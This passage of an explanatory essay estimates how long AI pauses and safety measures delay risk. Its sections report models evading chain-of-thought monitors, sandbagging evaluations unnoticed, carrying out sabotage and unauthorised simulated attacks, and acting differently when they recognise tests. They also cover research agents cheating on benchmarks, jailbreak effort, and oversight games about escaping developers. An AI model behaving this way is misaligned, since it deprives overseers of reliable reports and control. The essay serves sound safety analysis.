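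Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause if fewer people work on AI capabilities and researchers have less computing power for experiments. A secret project might also start with worse algorithms than the leader's, which the calculation doesn't account for. But AI systems that automate research could speed up progress, and a single invention can equal years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the average rate.

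Better hardware also helps rivals catch up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about threefold. Together, these improvements make a fixed budget go almost four times as far each year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would catch up in about 20 months.

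A rival that steals the leader's model doesn't have to catch up, and anyone can legally download a model that is a few months behind. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers learned in training, so users can run the models on their own computers and strip out the safety training. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

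Four months may be too low an estimate of how far open models lag. At 15 points a year, a gap of eight points amounts to more than six months. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months.

If open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, a closed developer's refusals and monitoring can keep a dangerous ability out of general use for only about that long. After that, someone can download a model with the same ability and no working protections. Open developers might fall further behind if they learn much of what they know from closed ones, as Gan's follower does. But if closed developers paused while open ones continued, the gap would close.

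### How long an agreement could last

An agreement to pause can become harder to sustain even while everyone obeys it. In Gan's model, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research, so the capability gap between them stays the same. Meanwhile, their total computing power doubles every six months. Because of this form of overhang, a follower that starts cheating later in the pause needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level, which leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

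Gan calculates when each country would still choose to comply. On a scale that combines survival, control over AI and costs, complying is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the other country does not find out in time. If the other country does find out in time, it restarts development and both end up in the open race. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

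As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to detect cheating faster to keep the chance at 32 per cent, which makes monitoring more expensive. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, the difference in value between complying and racing.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time if the follower starts cheating then | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.9 | Yes |
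| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.0 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.2 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.5 (just under) | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.8 | No |

The cost reaches the limit after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. This is the last date at which both countries would choose to continue the agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long.

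Halving the cost of monitoring extends the date to month 31.8, close to the end of Gan's three-year pause. Doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date moves earlier, to month 10.9. The date is the same if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, which suggests that limiting new data centres would help an agreement last.

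Gan also considers an agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors to check it. This lowers the simulated risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the payoffs raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. The follower could still catch up just as fast, but both countries would have more reason to comply and would be willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5. It would still outlast the original agreement if the extra inspections raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent.

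These dates depend on invented payoffs, and the model is a prisoner's dilemma only because Gan assumes that a lone cheat runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If governments thought the risk was above 34 per cent, cheating would be worth less than complying even if nobody discovered it. The situation would then be a stag hunt, and the countries would need inspections mainly to reassure each other. In Carlsmith's example, a country that rushes alone faces a 50 per cent risk, which is above the 34 per cent threshold.

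But when Gan uses the scenario's own estimates, in which a race at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower win than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. The threat gradually becomes believable as safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous. So a more dangerous race makes cooperation more valuable but can also make it harder to enforce.

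Deterring a country from cheating also takes less monitoring than stopping it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require each country to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, far more than the 1.5 it gains from complying. The minimum is enough to deter rational governments with Gan's payoffs, but not one that misjudges its interests.

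Rivals with equal computing power have even less time. A follower with the same six-month lag then needs only 4.4 months to draw level once the pause begins. No agreement is possible in this case at the original cost of monitoring, although one could begin if that cost were halved. However, Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main scenario, the leader has so much more computing power that it would still finish development first after waiting out the full 36 months. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less to gain from cheating.

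### A proposal for an international halt

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

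The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, 66 times the proposed limit. If the computing power needed to match GPT-5 kept falling threefold a year, a developer could do so within the limit in less than four years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

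Under the proposed agreement, inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and members could take stronger action against a project that came close to superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, a pause by the United States and China would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

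They concede that the halt would give up useful AI, cost companies and investors money, end the American lead, expose some secrets and create openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing is worse. Carlsmith also wants countries to try for restraint, but he worries more about these drawbacks.

### Power, lost ground and exposed secrets

Carlsmith's worry about concentrated power applies mainly to restraint between countries. Within a country, a regulator could approve AI systems without building any, as regulators already do with aircraft. No comparable neutral authority exists between countries, so enforcement might fall to a single country with military superiority, or to one international project that controls all the most advanced AI. He finds surveillance strong enough to detect secret work on algorithms more frightening than inspections of data centres.

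Scher and colleagues answer that unrestricted development would concentrate power even more. If a private company built an obedient superhuman AI, between one and ten people might control it. A halt would at least give governments time to create checks on that power. Carlsmith accepts that restraint could help in this way. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing their decisions and setting expiry dates for their powers. Those dates would conflict with a halt meant to last until alignment is solved.

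Democratic countries could also lose ground to authoritarian ones, most obviously if they restrict their own companies and the others do not. Carlsmith complains that people concerned about AI safety often dismiss this danger. In principle an agreement could freeze every country in its present position, but he thinks the leader might in practice lose some or all of its advantage.

Racing does not guarantee that advantage either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the United States could lose the race or provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, and that AI itself could win. In the stag hunt above, even a country that strongly dislikes the order its rival would impose can do better by holding back. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule would be almost as bad as extinction will be much harder to persuade to hold back.

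Carlsmith also worries that developers may have to reveal secrets to show that their next step is safe. Within one country, a company could give its evidence to a regulator that keeps it from competitors. Internationally, an American developer might have to show its methods to inspectors who work openly or secretly for China. If a leaked method cut the computing power needed by two-thirds, it would give a hidden project about a year's worth of algorithmic progress. Checking whether AI is safe enough to continue could therefore shorten the time developers can safely wait.

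The countries could share all their methods, but the leader would lose its algorithmic advantage, which it would badly want back if the agreement collapsed. Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI systems could one day check the evidence without revealing it. A pure ban avoids the problem until someone asks to proceed. Scher and colleagues suggest that the ban could end after years of successes in alignment research, with strong controls against misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. The members would then have to decide who controls that project and who may see its methods.

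## What experiments show about how long safety measures last

Rivals and thieves can cut a delay short, and a safety measure can also weaken as AI systems improve. The number of months it adds depends on how far it raises the catastrophe threshold and how fast that gain wears off. In the earlier example, the threshold was 15 points away on the Epoch Capabilities Index, capability grew by 15 points a year, and a measure that raised the threshold by five points added four months. If that gain wears off at five points a year, the measure adds no time, because the threshold has fallen back to its original level when capability reaches it. If the threshold were only three points away, the same measure would still add almost two and a half months, because capability would reach the threshold before most of the gain had worn off.

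No experiment has measured either quantity directly, because nobody knows where the threshold is. Researchers measure substitutes, such as how often an overseer catches a misbehaving model or how many hours an expert needs to get past a safeguard.

### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

The relay, in which each generation of AI helps secure the next, works only if weaker systems can supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it. They had many language models play both roles and used the results to give each model a chess-style Elo rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with a general Elo rating based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. A 400-point gap in the general rating means that people should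 prefer the higher-rated model's answers about ten times in eleven.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden culprit in it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that someone has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

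Even the result for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In most cases the success rate falls further as the gap grows.

These estimates already allow for intermediate steps. A trusted model can supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, but every step has to succeed. Under Engels and colleagues' formula, an overseer with a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability has a 50 per cent chance of controlling a system 400 points stronger in one step. Two steps of 200 points raise the chance to about 58 per cent, but four steps of 100 lower it to 52, because there are more chances to fail. If the overseer has no such advantage, a single step is best and succeeds only 9 per cent of the time.

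Whether oversight remains effective as AI improves depends on whether the overseer or the system it watches gains more from added ability. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but hardly better at getting past one. In Mafia, they were better at both roles but improved faster as overseers. In these three games, oversight should therefore not become less effective if the overseer improves as fast as the system it watches. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more from extra ability, which is worrying because much automated research consists of writing code. However, stronger attackers gained only because they produced working flaws more often, not because they hid them better, and that advantage might level off once every model can produce a working flaw.

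The strongest attackers in Backdoor Code did not clearly win more than half their games, even against the weakest overseers. The 10 per cent success rate therefore seems to come from extending the trend to stronger models than Engels and colleagues tested. The researchers also prompted the models to be deceptive, so the results may differ for a model that schemes without being prompted. In Wargames, another AI decided whether the escape had succeeded. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but for comparison, American regulators want the yearly chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000.

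### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and developers can have another AI read it for signs of misbehaviour. This helps an overseer somewhat in monitoring a stronger system, because noticing a stated plan is easier than inferring one from actions. Such monitoring works only while the chain of thought reveals what the model is doing.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that monitoring the model's chain of thought had become less reliable than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that a score for this control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. A high score is bad for monitoring because a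 model that can control what its reasoning looks like can also leave things out.

*Astra is hard to monitor* describes tests that OpenAI ran under two conditions. In one, OpenAI didn't interfere with the signals the model gave the monitor. In the other, it encouraged the model to evade the monitor, and this produced the most serious failures. Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitor noticing, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the danger may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

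It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Better alignment could make up for weaker monitoring, but only to a point. Suppose, with invented miss rates, that Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor misses 10 per cent of cases, leaving 10 undetected. If Astra misbehaves 50 times and the monitor misses 30 per cent, 15 go undetected. When misbehaviour halves, the miss rate can double before more cases go undetected. The number of flags can also fall because the monitor detects less, so the drop is not entirely independent evidence of better behaviour.

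The loss came with a single new model, and one change between two models is not enough to establish a trend. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring will very probably no longer work for the purpose developers now use it for, but this is a commentator's judgement. Developers can also influence the outcome, because the readability of a model's reasoning depends partly on how they build it.

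For this reason, some researchers worried more about Astra's design than about its test results. Astra uses a "looped Transformer", which passes its internal calculations through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so it can do more work before writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. A standard could preserve the time gained by monitoring, but companies would have to give up some efficiency.

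### How much effort it takes to misuse a model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's safeguards against misuse by having experts try to get past them. The experts look for a "universal jailbreak", a way to make the model answer a whole category of harmful requests that its developer has trained it to refuse. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 says that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

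AISI measured the 40-fold increase in effort over six months by comparing two particular models on certain kinds of request, and it says that protection varies widely between models. It found weaknesses in every system it tested. If effort kept growing at that rate, it would double about every five weeks, far faster than any published measure of capability. A later result shows no sign of such rapid growth. In spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, so six hours may underestimate how strong the released safeguards were.

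A safeguard that takes an expert six hours to defeat delays a capable attacker by less than a day. It can delay everybody else much longer, because most people who might misuse a model lack the skill or patience to get past it. It also gives the developer a chance to notice the attempt and close the gap. The protection weakens if somebody publishes a jailbreak or if attackers can automate the search for one. In February 2026, AISI announced its own automated technique, which it said works against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the number of expert hours needed to defeat a safeguard will be a weaker indicator of how many people can do it.

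The lag between closed and open-weight models has also shrunk, and a closed model's refusals are useful only until open-weight models catch up. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would therefore be useful for two to three months less than about a year before.

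### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so its protections have to last for as long as people keep copies. Developers usually add these protections at the end of training, when the model already has dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered out text related to biological threats before training several models from scratch, then compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

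Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The filter first searched documents for suspicious words. In one version, a small AI then checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version skipped that check and removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

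"Deep Ignorance" measured how long language models stay ignorant of biological threats after text about them is filtered out of the pretraining data. When the models were then trained on the missing material, they resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier protections generally failed within several hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this is long enough. They point out that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. The attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training material. The makers of the collection used in the experiments spent more than $200,000 on it and on related data and tests. That cost does not fall automatically as general AI capability improves, which makes filtering attractive as a lasting measure. But one group that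 paid it could share a retrained model with everyone else, and better AI might make the material cheaper to produce.

Filtering facts out of a model's training data doesn't remove its ability to use them, so filtering gives little protection when the model can get the information elsewhere. It also seems unsuited to preventing general habits such as producing abusive text, which a model can learn without specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding another type of protection helped, though no combination withstood every attack they tried.

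The models tested were small and much less capable than other open models of similar size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, so the result may not hold at larger scales. In October 2026 AISI reported a less encouraging result for filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins. The filter removed the abilities it targeted and left others intact, but AISI concluded that the protection was "not necessarily durable" against further training.

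### Whether automated researchers can use the time

A short delay may be enough if AI can do alignment research quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this research to teams of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic. Each team tried to correct one of ten failures in a small open model: complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, deceiving, flattering users' mistaken beliefs, inventing claims, showing social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

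Five agents worked on a failure at the same time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again. They could not train the model on a stronger model's answers or on the benchmarks' questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

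The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations, they helped in almost every case. In follow-up runs on flattery, however, complete teams closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

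The comparison favours the agents because they could try a method, see the score and improve it, whereas the humans had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct and that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. The agents were still much cheaper than the humans. Running one agent cost about $4 an hour, so a team of five would cost around $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the chips that trained the models. A human researcher received $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

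Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating their monitor detected, and they think a model that tried harder to hide its cheating might manipulate the tests.

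A more basic limitation is that researchers already knew how to measure the ten failures. Wei Dai would call them legible problems, and solving only those could remove companies' reason to wait. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with clear scores partly to avoid the unnoticed mistakes that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns about, so their success is not evidence that developers can avoid such mistakes on tasks without clear scores.

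They also expect alignment research to slow. An agent can test hundreds of ideas when training takes thirty minutes, but some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Alignment research might then fall behind capability research.

### Turning one result into months

The relay requires a weaker AI to correct a stronger one, but in most of the experiment the stronger AI corrected the weaker. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 (which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index) to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (158). That version had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment work. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic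 released.

By the time-left formula, a rise in the threshold is worth that rise divided by the yearly growth in capability. Applying it here requires several generous assumptions:

- Without this work, developers could safely use models only up to Sonnet 5's level of 156.
- Correcting the ten failures makes a model at 158 equally safe, even though its score is still below that of the released version.
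- Capability continues to grow by 15 points a year, and the extra safety does not speed it up.

The threshold then rises by two points, which gains 2 ÷ 15 of a year, or about 1.6 months. If the work raised the threshold by only half a point, it would gain about 12 days.

Even 12 days is longer than the 60 hours the work took, and capability would rise by only a tenth of a point in that time. If AI systems could repeat this success with every new model, alignment would easily keep up. But they would have to do so seven or eight times a year, and a serious mistake could carry over into the next round. If each round had a 5 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, people would have about a 68 per cent chance of getting through the first year and about an even chance of getting through 22 months. If the chance of a fatal mistake were 1 per cent, their chance of getting through the first year would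 be 93 per cent.

The 1.6-month figure is probably an upper limit. Anthropic's ordinary training already gave a better score, so the experiment may have shown a faster way to do part of the same work, but it didn't make any new level of capability safe. Sonnet 5 also improved the model against the same kind of simulated audit that produced the final score, which could make the improvement look larger than it was. The two-point difference is well within the index's uncertainty, so the supposedly weaker model may not have been weaker.

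### Why these results may not hold for stronger systems

Current oversight methods work partly because models reason in readable text, have limited ability to manipulate tests, and process information in ways that researchers can partly interpret. Future systems may lack these features. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. AISI concludes that newer oversight methods are not yet mature enough to replace what developers may lose.

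The experts disagreed about how much the decline in readable reasoning matters. Some doubted that hidden reasoning would replace written reasoning. The experts also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, could prevent harm without access to its reasoning. If it can, the decline will shorten monitoring's useful life much less.

As a model gets better at recognising tests, a safety measure can appear stronger even while it weakens. AISI says that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent. If the next version behaves the same in real use but recognises 90 per cent of tests, they will measure 1 per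 cent and may credit their safety training with the improvement. Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this in their work on larger models by rejecting any method that made a model more aware of being tested.

Tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. OpenAI found that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did. In September 2026 AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, because a model may follow its limits more closely in ordinary programming work and less closely in a simulated cyberattack. A developer who relied on average results could miss the situation that mattered most.

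AISI adds that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so they may not notice when a measure weakens.

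## Evidence from research moratoria, wildfires and car safety

Experiments on AI safety measures cover only a few models over a few years, but other fields have longer records. Three times, biologists have paused research they considered dangerous and later resumed it, which gives some idea of how well people use a delay. Cappelen and colleagues fear that AI safety measures will lead to worse harm later, and researchers have studied whether putting out small fires or making cars safer has that effect.

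In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) compared the earliest of these pauses with preparations for advanced AI. The research on flu viruses, wildfires and cars was not about AI, so applying its lessons to AI is an extrapolation.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They called the result recombinant DNA and usually multiplied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer.

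In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself, for example in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the voluntary pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

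The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Three working groups prepared reports on the dangers. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that one group arrived with an extensive analysis, while another misunderstood the schedule and wrote its draft the night before the conference opened. At the meeting, participants developed the idea of "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. One group worked late into the night to design a safer virus.

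*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the terms for restarting the paused research. Scientists could resume most experiments if their precautions matched the estimated risk. They still had to postpone work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, or with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. Four or five participants voted against the draft, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had signed the letter calling for the pause. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, adopted the recommendations as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

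NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and could withhold funding from anyone who broke them. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979 but passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to pause some of their work again while a citizens' board reviewed it, as Time's *Doomsday* reports. NIH eased its rules in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm. The seven-month pause had led to almost four years of strict precautions.

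Fredrickson points out that biologists ultimately had to answer their questions by running the experiments they had postponed. A longer pause might therefore have taught them little, but a short one gave them time to agree on rules under which they could keep learning. AI developers would face a similar difficulty during a pause, because researchers have to run an advanced system to study it.

The danger turned out to be very small. Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments over twenty years with no documented harm to public health. Grace concludes that the feared hazards were close to non-existent, though scientists disagree about whether people should have known this in 1975. The episode is good evidence that researchers can stop and agree on rules, but it isn't an example of a pause preventing a catastrophe.

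Grace also considers how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. In one example, organisms escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of escape. The procedures halve the harm if the organisms cause only stomach aches, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. The real precautions were also weaker than they seemed, because the supposedly crippled bacteria were hardier than scientists believed.

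Grace is unsure whether the participants would have shut down the field if it had looked more dangerous, because many wanted to continue their experiments and avoid government regulation. The precautions did at least improve everyday laboratory safety. Before the controversy, researchers commonly drew virus cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

### Two pauses on virus research

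By late 2011 two teams had made versions of H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, that spread readily between ferrets. The US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, as Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including scientists from both teams, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

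The pause lasted about a year, six times as long as planned. Researchers used the time to explain the benefits of the work, while governments reviewed the safety rules. The reviews reached different conclusions about laboratory containment. A Dutch commission still considered an enhanced form of the second-highest level sufficient, but Canada's public health agency required the highest. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that scientists whose governments and institutions had approved the work should resume it.

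The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 with a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They acknowledged the work's risks but thought the benefits outweighed them, because a virus that spreads between mammals could also emerge in nature. The scientists who declared the pause over were the same ones who wanted to do the experiments, although they still needed official approval. An AI company that decides for itself when a pause has achieved enough has a similar conflict of interest.

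The third pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which make viruses such as influenza, SARS and MERS more contagious or more deadly. Steenhuysen (2017), in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, reports that this followed safety breaches at federal laboratories that handled anthrax and bird flu. The government used the time to formally assess the risks and benefits. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months.

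From then on, an independent panel had to assess the safety, benefits and ethics of the riskiest proposals before the government could fund them, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). Some scientists still doubted that the benefits outweighed the dangers. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* adds that experts did not know how journals should publish the results responsibly. The pause had covered only federal money, and NIH's director said the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout, Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports.

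The breaches that led to this pause resemble the warning incidents that some people hope will slow down AI. They produced a partial pause and a new review process, but no lasting ban. In 1974, by contrast, biologists stopped before any accident. All three pauses ended, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who shares Bostrom's worry that a temporary halt to AI might become permanent. But people managed to arrange a pause in all three cases, so we can't learn much from them about how often such attempts fail.

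### Why an AI pause would be harder to arrange

| Activity | Who had to stop | Commercial pressure | Visibility of the work | Worst failure people feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field whose leaders could meet in one room | Low, though Stanford filed for a patent during the pause | Scientists published their results | An epidemic or a rise in cancer |
| H5N1 flu | A few dozen researchers | Low | Scientists published their results | A pandemic |
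| Gain-of-function research | Laboratories that needed US government grants | Low | Officials reviewed grant proposals | A pandemic |
| Advanced AI | Several companies in at least two countries | Very high | Large data centres are visible, but companies keep methods secret | Human extinction |

Humanity would probably survive even a terrible pandemic and could then change the rules, but it might not survive a loss of control over AI. A biologist who broke the pause would have had to publish the work to get credit for it, which would have exposed the breach. An AI company can profit from a more capable model without revealing how it built the model. NIH funded most recombinant DNA research, but no public body funds most AI development. The nearest equivalent would be a government that controlled access to computing power.

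The biologists had the harder task in one respect, because by 1974 many laboratories could easily make recombinant DNA, whereas few organisations can afford to train the most capable AI models.

Grace found that both cases involved new and complex risks that people could not safely learn about by trial and error. But eminent biologists led the calls for caution, while AI researchers rarely did in 2015. The biologists were also worried about experiments they could already perform, whereas most AI safety work at the time concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. Both differences have since narrowed, because AI companies now employ many of the people who warn about the danger, and some of them expect it within a few years.

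### Small fires and large fires

*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which fighting wildfires can make the remaining ones worse. In the suppression paradox, putting out a fire leaves fuel unburned, which makes later fires harder to stop. The suppression bias arises because firefighters can easily put out mild fires but not extreme ones, so the fires that escape are more severe on average, even if no fuel has built up.

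Kreider and colleagues used a computer simulation because there are almost no landscapes where people let every fire burn. They simulated thousands of fires and changed only the firefighters' response. Under "maximum" suppression, only the most extreme fires escaped. Under "progressive" suppression, firefighters concentrated on the more intense fires and let more of the mild ones burn. The team repeated the simulations with increasingly dry fuel, as happens when the climate warms, and with increasing amounts of fuel.

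| Response | Share of each fire that burned severely | Years for burned area to double as fuel dries | Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | Baseline | 39 | 94 |
| Maximum suppression | More than twice the baseline | 14 | 19 |
| Progressive suppression | 15 to 17% below the baseline | 44 | 133 |

Maximum suppression of wildfires raised their average severity by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, about as much as 102 years of drying from climate change. The burned area also grew faster, because suppression worked well in mild conditions but failed as conditions became extreme. AI safeguards that work only on weaker systems would follow the same pattern.

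However, suppression reduced the total area burned. Suppose 99 fires each burn one hectare and another burns 100. If firefighters put out the 99 small ones, the total falls from 199 hectares to 100. The average fire grows from about 2 hectares to 100, but only because the small ones are gone.

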